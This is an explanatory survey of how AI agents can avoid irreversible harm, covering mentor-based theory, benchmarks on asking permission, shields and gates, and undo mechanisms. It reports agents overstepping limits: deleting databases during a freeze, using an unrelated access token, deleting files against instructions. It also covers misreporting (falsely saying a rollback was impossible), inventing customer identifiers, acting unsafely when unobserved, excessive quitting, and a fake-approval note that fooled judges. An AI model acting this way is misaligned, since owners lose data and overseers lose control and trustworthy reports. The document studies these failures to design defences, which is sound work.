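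If we count only how the bounds scale with the planning horizon, a horizon of about a million steps gives an average regret of 3% and about 32 delegations. But the regret bound also grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so it reaches 100% with ten hypotheses.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that collects its world models, starting with the most probable, until they make up a share β of its total belief, say 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best. It defers to the mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every option has a worst-case result of zero.

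Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For the true model of the world, consider a twin that is identical until some event E occurs, after which all rewards are zero. As long as E has never happened, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the twin never loses weight relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the twin, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

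(1 − β) / w

where w is the initial probability of the twin. If w is 0.1%, keeping this chance below 1% takes a β of 99.999%.

This guarantee is the most relevant of these to delayed and hidden harm, because nobody has to describe E in advance or even recognise it when it happens. However, the theorem does not rule out the mentor causing E, and it no longer covers E once E has happened. For example, if the administrator has already lost one lease, the theorem does not cover the agent losing another.

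| | Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Candidate mentor policies and a measure of similarity | A finite list of hypotheses, including the true one | A possibly infinite list of models, including the true ones |
| Mentor | Any fixed policy from the set | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | Any policy on the list |
| Reward | Approaches the mentor's | Approaches the best possible | Eventually at least the mentor's, from wherever the agent is |
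| Questions | Share approaches zero | Share approaches zero | Probability approaches zero |
| Main obstacle | Number of dimensions | Number of hypotheses | Too much computation, except for very simple lists |

Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee compares the agent with the mentor from wherever the agent is. An agent already in Hell would satisfy it, because the mentor could do no better there. Only the theorem about unprecedented events protects against getting there.

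Approximations may lose that protection. A common safeguard keeps a trained model statistically close to another model that predicts trusted behaviour. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* shows that this safeguard does not reliably control an advanced agent.

### When the mentor can't see the harm either

In all three approaches, the agent is only as safe as the mentor's choices. The 2024 paper calls for a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

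If the agent does ask about the backup provider's renewal notice, but the administrator also mistakes it for advertising and says to archive it, the company still loses its files. The agent's regret is zero, however, because the administrator would have lost them too. Under local generalization, the agent then treats similar notices as familiar and archives them without asking, and it won't find out that the answer was wrong until a disk fails.

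A mentor who acts safely alone can also give an agent harmful advice. Suppose an administrator empties the trash every Friday, which is harmless because the administrator never puts leases in it. The agent puts leases there by mistake and on Friday asks what to do. The administrator, who doesn't know about the leases, tells it to empty the trash. Like DAgger's guarantee, the theorems assume that the person responds to the full state, which isn't possible when the error is hidden.

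The form of the question matters too. In these theories, the mentor chooses the action. Most real agents propose an action and ask for approval, so the mentor has to judge it instead. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if it is so complicated that the mentor would never carry it out unprompted. An administrator who has to free up space might never touch "scans_tmp", but might still approve a request to delete temporary scans. Asking "What would you do with this folder?" is safer than asking "May I delete it?", although it takes the mentor more work to answer.

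*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that asking users for facts they may not know uses up their patience without making the agent less uncertain. If nobody in the office knows whether another copy of the leases exists, the agent should look for one or leave the folder alone. The same survey finds that handing over to a person helps most before the agent has committed itself, and may help less as side effects build up.

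### Do language-model agents ask?

None of these theorems describes how current language models behave. Several recent experiments measure whether the models ask at all.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Some scenarios came in pairs that were meant to differ in one feature, such as whether a file was moved to the trash or permanently deleted. Models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible, depending on the model. The effect was far larger when the user had not requested the action, with a drop of 78 to 100 points. The irreversibility figures are rough because they come from 12 pairs, some of which also differed in another way.

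Models asked for permission much less often when they had to do the task themselves. In 48 of the scenarios, Pochampally first showed them a proposed action and asked for a decision, then gave them the same task with simulated tools. The rate of asking fell for all ten models. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed with human annotators the most, it fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the settings differed in several ways. For example, the second never mentioned permission. But a test in which a model only judges proposed actions may greatly overstate how often the model will check with its user.

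An agent can also recognise a risk and still take it. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded agent runs just before a risky decision and let 20 models choose the next action. When the task could be done safely, the leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases. When it could not, and the models had to ask, refuse or suggest something else, the leading models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases and most open models in 58% to 83%. One small model acted unsafely about half the time even when its reasoning had spelled out the harmful consequences.

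In the same study, the researchers took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and removed the chance for anyone to review the action before it took effect. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of them. For example, models that had held back customers' personal data shared it once the user had approved sharing in advance and become unavailable. This is the opposite of what a safe agent should do, since an agent without a mentor has more reason to be careful.

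Instructions help if they are specific. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and serious risks. Telling the models they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them they *must* quit if they needed more information or couldn't rule out negative consequences raised it by 0.40 and reduced helpfulness by only 0.03. The researchers attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act".

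The loss of helpfulness probably wouldn't be as small in everyday work. The researchers chose tasks that were likely to go wrong, and most models had low helpfulness scores to begin with. Claude 4 Sonnet, which improved the most, quit 72% of the tasks. An agent that quit routine filing that often would be useless, and people would soon stop reading its questions.

Asking according to the stakes would be better. If losing a folder is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever the chance of losing it exceeds 0.1%. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that telling models how much worse a loss is than a question influenced them only when they reasoned at length before deciding. The agent also has to know that the loss would be permanent, which it doesn't know in Heaven or Hell.

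Asking for help prevents harm only if the person gives the right answer. If an agent asks before half of its irreversible mistakes, and the person refuses 75.8% of unsafe requests, as Hossain and colleagues' best-informed reviewers did, asking prevents about 38% of the agent's irreversible mistakes.

Written rules work much better where developers can supply them. When a policy stated which actions needed approval, the three models that Pochampally tested decided correctly at least 97% of the time. The rule "Ask before every permanent deletion" would have made the storage agent stop before it emptied the trash, but it wouldn't have made the agent ask before archiving the renewal notice, because nobody would think to list archiving an email as irreversible.

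## What can a shield block, and what must be known to build one?

A written rule such as "Ask before every permanent deletion" protects the company's leases only if the agent follows it. A *shield* enforces a rule from outside the agent by checking each action the agent proposes and blocking or replacing any that would break the rule. HIRL's Blocker worked this way, but it learned what to block from a person's decisions. If developers instead start from an explicit rule and a model of the environment, they can sometimes prove that the agent will never break the rule.

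### From a rule to a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe how a computer can construct a shield before the agent takes its first action:

1. The developers state the rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) requires a tank to stay below 100 litres forever.
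2. The computer translates the rule into an automaton, a diagram of states and arrows that keeps track of the run so far. If the run breaks the rule, the automaton enters an error state.
3. The developers write a rough model of the environment. It must allow for everything that the environment might do, but it needs no probabilities and can leave out details that don't affect the rule.
4. The computer combines the automaton and the model into a game. The environment makes any move that the model allows, the agent responds with an action, and the agent wins if the run never enters an error state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can win however the environment behaves. To find it, the computer starts with all safe states, removes those from which the environment can force the agent out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes.
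5. The shield blocks every action that could take the agent out of the winning region.

Step 4 lets the shield act before anything looks wrong. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. Once it is too late to brake, the car is outside the winning region, even though it is still on the road. The border of the winning region is a cautious version of the point of no return, because beyond it some action may still avert the harm, but none is certain to.

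### A water tank with a slow valve

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank. Every second, a controller decides whether the inflow valve is open or closed. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, which in whole litres means a level from 1 to 99. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For opening, that rule is

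G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

If the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must still be open at the two steps after that. In the worst case, opening the valve therefore adds 2 litres a step for three steps, or 6 litres. Working backwards from 99 gives the upper edge of the winning region:

| Steps for which the valve must still stay open | Highest level at which the controller can rule out an overflow |
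|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 95 |
| 3 (about to open) | 93 |

So the shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Similarly, it blocks closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because a valve that has just closed stays closed for three steps, and the tank can lose 3 litres in that time.

A check that looks only one step ahead would miss this. At a level of 96, it predicts at most 98 after the next step and lets the controller open the valve. If the level does reach 98, the check detects the problem too late, because keeping the valve open could raise the level to 100 and closing it would break the three-second rule.

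Longer delays make a shield more restrictive when the model is imprecise. Over three steps, the level may rise by between 0 and 6 litres. If the valve had to stay open for 33 steps, the level could rise by between 0 and 66 litres. The shield would then have to block opening the valve when the level is above 33 litres, even though the tank usually would not have overflowed.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the computer constructed the shield in less than a second. In simulation, learning algorithms found the best policy much sooner with the shield than without it.

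### What the model has to contain

Suppose the storage agent must keep a copy of every signed lease at all times. In the 50-step storage run, a shield would let the agent put the leases in the trash, from which it can still restore them, but not empty the trash. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, in that they block an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

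In the ten-step log, the storage system emptied the trash on schedule right after step 7. If the model includes that schedule, the shield permits only restoring the folder at step 7. Otherwise, the shield lets the agent carry on and the leases are lost.

Developers can also include what they don't know in the model. If nobody has checked what "scans_tmp" contains, the model can let the environment choose its contents, which may include leases. The shield then blocks emptying the trash until somebody checks, so the company loses some time but no leases. This works only for gaps the developers know about. If the real environment does something the model rules out, the game counts this as a win for the agent, and the proof no longer guarantees anything.

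Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model, but they argue that this is unavoidable when an action is safe in some states and unsafe in others. The shield also needs access to the relevant facts. In one of their tests, an agent played the submarine game Seaquest from the screen image alone, while the shield received the oxygen level, the depth and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator.

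A run must also start inside the winning region, which an earlier hidden error may prevent. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated power grid that was already overloaded. A gate that accepted only actions ending the overload at once recovered none of 21 runs, because each repair took several steps. A gate that also accepted partial progress, as long as no line became noticeably worse, recovered all 21.

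### A list of safe actions or a correction

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, so the agent must be able to work with a changing list. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose first and substitutes a safe action if the choice is unsafe. It works even with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

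When a post-posed shield rejects an action during training, developers can either penalise that action or give it the reward earned by its replacement. Neither method guarantees that the agent will stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training, as HIRL's Blocker does.

Replacing an unsafe action with a safe one works well for a valve, which has only two settings. An email with the wrong attachment has no obvious safe replacement, so guards for language-model agents more often block the action and send the agent an explanation.

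### Allowing some risk

The game assumes the worst possible behaviour from the environment. In a factory where other robots move unpredictably, almost any move might end in a collision, and a shield that ruled out every risk would leave the agent nothing to do. Jansen and colleagues introduced *probabilistic shields*, which instead use a model with probabilities to calculate how likely each action is to lead to a violation. The shield blocks any action whose risk is too far above that of the safest one available. If the safest action has a 1% risk, for example, the shield might allow risks of up to 2%. The safest action is always allowed, even when it is dangerous.

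Calculating these risks for every state in advance takes exponentially more work as the environment gets more complex. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) calculate the risks during the run instead. While a robot is still moving down a corridor, their shield works out the risk of each choice it will have at the end. The shield looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can miss harms that come later.

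ProbGuard applies a similar idea to language-model agents and learns its probabilities from recorded runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour in household tasks by 65%, while agents still completed 80% of the tasks. In driving scenarios, it gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds ahead without false alarms. But ProbGuard can't learn the probability of a harm that never occurred in the recorded runs.

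### Which rules can a gate enforce?

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks what a guard for a tool-using agent can guarantee when nobody can undo the agent's actions. The guard, or *gate*, allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect. Ray requires that the actions that go through never break the rule it enforces, whatever the agent proposes, and that the gate never alter a run that would have complied anyway.

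Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements only for *safety rules*. A rule is a safety rule if every violation becomes definite at some particular step, after which nothing can repair it. "Never pay one recipient more than $1,000 a day" is a safety rule, and to enforce it the gate only has to keep a running total for each recipient and day. (The gate must also have enough memory and information to recognise the step at which the rule breaks.)

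A gate that must allow or block each action at once can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." If it allows a payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the gate can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an agent that would have confirmed it. Waiting for a definite violation doesn't help, because the confirmation could always still come, which is why this is not a safety rule. A system that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives could enforce it.

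Developers can often replace such a rule with a similar one that a gate can enforce, such as "No payment before its confirmation". They can also set a limit. If at most three other actions may come between a payment and its confirmation, the gate can block the fourth. But the gate can't make the agent confirm, and if the agent stops acting, the payment stays unconfirmed without breaking the rule.

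Ray's proof treats a blocked action as harmless because it has no effect outside the agent. This is reasonable for payments, but not for the water tank, which runs dry if the valve stays closed, or for a backup that lapses because nobody renewed it. Preventing such errors of omission requires a shield that can act as well as refuse, and a model in which time passes while the agent does nothing.

The rules can also be hard to check. Ray proves that if a rule language has two counters that can go up and down, no program can always determine whether a given set of rules would ever block anything. A program can always determine this for simpler languages, which can still express spending caps and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access".

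### When the gate has to judge

A shield can check whether a payment exceeds a cap with simple arithmetic, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgement, usually from a language model that makes mistakes. Developers choose how likely a violation must look before the shield blocks an action. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless actions. Ray shows that, for any given information, there is a best possible trade-off between these two errors, which no combination of judges using the same information can beat.

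Better information can improve the trade-off. Ray presented each of 123 actions twice in identical words, once as the user's request and once as an instruction from an untrusted document. A judge that reads only the action can't tell the two versions apart. When the judges could also read the context, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 97% of the pairs, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 56%.

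Ray also tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful, and set each judge's threshold with a statistical method that guarantees it will miss, on average, no more than a chosen share of violations. With a limit of 10%, no judge clearly beat Gemma-2-9B, which missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a limit of 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything.

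The result at 5% is little evidence of how good the judges are, because each calibration set contained only 17 or 18 harmful instructions, and this method needs at least 19 to guarantee a 5% miss rate, however good the judge is. If the developers divide the permitted risk equally among the steps, keeping the risk of a 50-step run below 5% requires a miss rate of 0.1% per step, for which the method needs 999 harmful examples. Few companies have that many examples of a disaster they are trying to prevent, although Ray describes a version that calibrates on whole runs and so avoids dividing the risk among steps.

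Attackers can also mislead a judge. When Ray added to each harmful instruction a short note claiming that an administrator had approved it, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

### Blocking changes what the agent proposes next

An agent usually continues after a block. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. A developer can't tell from logs of runs without a gate which system they have, so they have to rerun the agent with the gate in place.

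Ray did this with a small agent that read documents in which attackers had hidden instructions. Each row covers 949 runs:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lenient (7-billion-parameter judge) | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict (3-billion-parameter judge) | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented about nine in ten successful attacks, but the agent completed 29% fewer tasks. The lenient gate reduced task completion only slightly, and its effect on attacks may be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks with and without the lenient gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. A developer who counted only the 29 attacks it prevented would greatly overestimate its value.

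### Guards that enforce written procedures

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a simple language for writing rules about agents. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. A rule for the storage agent could be triggered by a permanent deletion, check whether another copy exists and, if none does, ask the administrator. Hand-written rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. When a language model wrote the rules for household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

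An agent also needs to find a permitted way to finish its task. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business-class seat on a short flight. The company's manual forbids this unless there is an urgent reason. Without a guard, agents often invented a reason. The guard AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but gave the agent no alternative, and in 5 of the runs the agent booked no flight.

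MENTOR adapts shield synthesis to such manuals. Language models translate the manual into temporal logic and into constraints on the details of each action, such as the class of a ticket. A program solves the resulting game and marks which actions are unsafe and which move the task forward. During a run, another language model converts the request and any free-text results into facts that the shield can use. If the agent tries to book business class, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy.

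Developers can deliver these decisions in two ways, which resemble the two kinds of shield. The prompt version lets the agent propose an action, then returns a refusal and advice. The token version changes the model's token probabilities so that the model can't write the name of an unsafe tool and is more likely to write the name of a useful one.

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. These are the percentages for three of their task sets with the prompt version:

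| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

Weaker agents sometimes gained much more. Llama 3.1's success rate on a set of banking tasks rose from 0% to 76%. Success means both finishing the task and following the manual, so not all the remaining failures are violations. Still, those failures show that a formally constructed shield doesn't make the whole system reliable.

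A guard can also make an agent less successful. With the small model Gemma 4 on the operations tasks, DynaGuard, which uses a language model as judge, lowered success from 51% to 28%, while AgentSpec raised it to 62% and MENTOR to 72%. In one airline run, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it had misread the manual.

MENTOR also tries to enforce duties. It blocks the agent from ending the run while something required is undone, and reminds the agent of the next useful step. But it can't force the agent to act, as Ray's theorem would predict, and in these tests it stopped blocking after 25 calls.

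### The "verifier tax"

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured what a guard costs on simulated airline and retail tasks. Before each action, a *verifier* compared it with the company's policy. If it rejected the action, the agent could revise it, but after three rejections in a row the system carried out the last proposal anyway. The agent and the verifier used the same model. The table gives percentages of all runs:

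| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed without a violation, no verifier | Completed without a violation, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" to mean the extra computation, with agents processing 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text when a verifier was used. Dantas and colleagues use the term for the contrast between how many unsafe proposals the verifier intercepted (up to 94%) and how often agents completed tasks safely (mostly below 5%). They attribute this contrast to agents looking for other unsafe routes after a block, but rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

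The table doesn't support that explanation well, because safe completion was just as rare without a verifier. Blocks also reduced success only modestly. Runs with a rejection but no technical error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. These agents were weak, and the verifier missed their most common violation.

That violation was inventing identifiers. When a customer hesitated to share personal details, one agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, which the test system accepted, and completed the task. An audit found invented identifiers in about 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, so the high interception rate presumably covers only violations the verifier could recognise. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier the agent did not obtain from an earlier lookup. This safety rule needs no judgement, but they have not tested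 it.

Enforcement does not always lower task success either. Agent-C is a guard that replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one while the model is writing it. Dantas and colleagues report that it achieved full compliance on retail and airline tasks and raised the task completion rate.

### Harms that nobody specified

The main objection to shields is that they prevent only the harms somebody has specified. A rule about leases does not cover the backup contract. If a rule is wrong, the shield enforces it anyway and reports no problem.

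Language models can write rules quickly, but not always correctly. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which models translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language. The output was grammatically valid up to 96% of the time, but only 25% of GPT-4o's translations and 34% of the best specially trained model's had the intended meaning. Those models are old, and the test did not involve safety rules. But MENTOR's results also depend on which model writes the rules. The small model Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of the operations tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, and on 34% when Claude Sonnet wrote them.

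A rule can cover harms that nobody had in mind. "Never destroy the last copy of a file" protects leases, payroll data and documents whose importance nobody has yet noticed. Requiring that the agent always be able to return to an earlier state covers more harms, but it also blocks legitimate steps that can't be undone.

Developers can also add a rule after each failure they can trace, though this comes too late to prevent the first irreversible loss. Companies can avoid some first losses by adopting rules based on one another's accidents, since agents at different companies can make the same mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

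A judge that relies on general knowledge may recognise a danger that no rule covers, but it brings back missed violations and false blocks. Dantas and colleagues suggest combining early warnings with hard blocks for the most severe and certain violations. For the storage agent, the administrator could set fixed rules for permanent deletion, payments and messages to outsiders, and leave other actions to a judge with a fairly lenient threshold. These rules don't cover archiving, so only the judge could stop the agent from archiving the backup renewal notice.

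## What can be undone after an agent has acted?

Some wrong actions will get past every reviewer and shield. The damage then depends on whether anyone can reverse them, which is usually settled before the agent acts.

### Four deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it could not roll the database back. The rollback worked when Lemkin used it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback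 that also reverts database changes.

The second company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how it lost its database and backups in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. Railway asked for no confirmation and kept the volume's backups on the volume itself. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and calendars.

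Railway recovered all of the deleted data, as the company's Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case a data centre fails, but Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the data came from them. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's confirmation of the recovery, dated 27 April. Other accounts leave the recovery out. Techzine reports that months of data could not be fully recovered, and the AI-generated entry in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists significant data loss. A count of irreversible accidents based on such reports would wrongly include this one.

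In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a test copy of a project. Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) explains that the copy contained 614 Windows links, which look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. A clean-up script that the agent had written followed these links into the original project and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. By the developer's count, 48,218 of them belonged to the live project. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to leave the originals alone, and that ten earlier repair tasks had gone well. The project's version history, stored in the same folder, kept the file names but lost the contents. There was no current copy elsewhere, and none of these reports mentions a recovery. The story rests on the developer's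 Reddit post, which has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*.

The last case is the mildest. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude came back from lunch to find his current syllabus and a year of notes gone. He recovered everything from Dropbox's version history, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* also reports a recovery through Dropbox.

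| Accident | Time the deletion took | How the owner found out | Did the data come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Seconds, by the agent's own account | On returning to the project | Yes, through Replit's rollback |
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Within ten minutes | Yes, from the cloud host after three days |
| 48,000 files | 103 seconds | The agent reported it when the script had finished | No recovery reported |
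| Law notes | Not reported | On returning from lunch | Yes, from Dropbox's version history |

None of these reports describes a warning before the deletion. A warning would have needed to come very early, because the script in the third case removed more than 500 files a second. Discovering the error early made little difference. The developer with the 48,000 files heard about it within two minutes and apparently still lost them, while Baude was away at lunch and lost nothing. In all three recoveries, a copy had survived somewhere the agent's command did not reach.

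The agents' own accounts deserve little weight. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That may be true, but the model wrote this afterwards, in answer to an angry question, so it isn't a record of what caused the deletion. If Lemkin had believed the Replit agent's statement and started again from scratch, he would have made a repairable loss permanent. An owner should check the storage system or ask the company that runs it before giving up on the data.

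### Irreversible for whom?

Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), antjanlaban asked whether Railway could recover the data from any copy. The thread ends with a support employee's answer that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the website. If Railway's offsite copies cover every customer, as Abdelwahab writes, this data may have been recoverable too.

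*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes a similar case with a different host, in which a Claude Code agent deleted the database of Alexey Grigorev's teaching platform, DataTalks.Club. It reports that Amazon's cloud service AWS restored the database within 24 hours, after Grigorev had upgraded to a more expensive support plan.

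Data recovery in these cases depended partly on which copies the host kept and partly on how much effort its staff would make for the particular customer. A company can't count on its founder reaching the host's chief executive over a weekend.

### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four classes by what they do to the world outside the agent. An action may have no effect, it may have an exact inverse, or it may be *compensable*, meaning that a further action can make the result acceptable without erasing it. In the last class, no compensation exists or it costs too much. These are ten things the storage agent might do:

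| Action | Class | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| List the files in a folder | No effect | None needed |
| Rename a folder | Exactly undoable | Restore the old name |
| Move a file to another internal folder | Exactly undoable | Move it back |
| Put a folder in the trash | Exactly undoable until someone empties the trash | Restore it |
| Overwrite a spreadsheet that has version history | Exactly undoable | Restore the earlier version |
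| Archive the backup provider's renewal notice | Exactly undoable until the contract lapses | Return it to the inbox |
| Email a client the wrong deadline | Compensable | Send a correction |
| Pay an invoice twice | Compensable | Ask for a refund |
| Put the salary spreadsheet where a client reads it | Irreversible | None |
| Empty the trash with the only copy of the leases in it | Irreversible | None |

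An action's class depends on the circumstances in which it is taken. Overwriting a spreadsheet is exactly undoable with version history and irreversible without it, even though the agent runs the same command. The class can also change with time. Archiving the renewal notice is the most harmless change in the table only until the contract lapses. Similarly, a correction sent to the client helps much less if the client has already canceled a trip because of the wrong deadline.

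Six of these ten actions have no effect or an exact inverse. The formula in *Revisable by Design* therefore implies that a run of 50 actions would contain at least 20 that cannot be fully undone. This holds only if the agent uses every tool equally often. Agents list files far more often than they pay invoices, so the real number would be much lower.

### Checkpoints and undo stacks

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the state at one moment, and rollback means restoring that copy. The person restoring it doesn't need to know what went wrong afterwards, which helps when a script has changed thousands of files. But rollback also erases later work by other people, as in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests. If colleagues make 200 changes a day to the company's storage and someone discovers an error after ten days, restoring the checkpoint from before the error erases about 2,000 of their changes.

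An app's code and database also have to match after a restore. Replit's *Data recovery* warns customers that the two are restored separately. A customer who restores only one may end up with an app that expects a column the database no longer has. Restoring a database is also risky because it replaces the current data. Customers who restore the wrong backup need Replit's support staff to recover the newer data.

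An *undo stack* keeps more of the good work. The system saves an inverse for each action and, to undo, runs the inverses one at a time, latest first. Suppose the agent renames the folder "Leases" to "Leases 2025" and then creates an empty folder called "Leases". Undoing the rename first would fail because the new folder has taken the old name, so the system has to remove the new folder before it reverses the rename.

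*Revisable by Design* describes an algorithm for users who change their minds during a run. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, keeps everything before that point and undoes the rest. But the algorithm as printed undoes those actions from earliest to latest, which is the wrong order and would fail on the two folders. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, covering event planning, travel and report writing, the method did about as well as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

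STRATUS, a 2025 system in which several agents repair faults in cloud services, reverses any attempted repair that leaves the service in a worse state before it tries another. This suits services whose health a program can measure within minutes. It would not help with the leases, because the storage works just as well without them.

### A compensating action for every step

Many useful tasks include steps that can't be exactly reversed. In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* for long jobs that a database can't treat as a single all-or-nothing change. The developer splits the job into steps and prepares a compensating action for each one. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

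Say the storage agent has to move the company's archive to a cheaper provider.

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open an account with the new provider | Close the account |
| 2 | Copy the archive | Delete the copy |
| 3 | Pay the first year's fee | Ask for a refund |
| 4 | Email clients the new download links | Send a correction |
| 5 | Delete the archive at the old provider | None |

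If the mail server rejects the message in step 4, the system requests the refund, deletes the copy and closes the account. The company ends up roughly where it started, perhaps minus a cancellation fee. Step 5 has no compensating action, so it comes last, where no later step can fail and require undoing it.

A saga gives weaker protection than a database transaction because other people can see the job while it is half done. If the mail system sends half of the messages in step 4 before it fails, some clients will already have followed the new links. Compensating actions can also fail. If the provider refuses the refund, a person has to sort it out.

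Hidden errors are a bigger problem because a saga undoes its earlier steps only when a step reports failure. If the copy in step 2 silently leaves out 12 files, the system carries on and deletes the originals in step 5, including the only copies of those files. Developers can prevent this by adding a step that compares the two archives before the deletion, but they have to think of adding it. SagaLLM, a 2025 framework that applies sagas to groups of language-model agents, uses separate agents to check the work between steps for this sort of error.

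### Letting the agent go back

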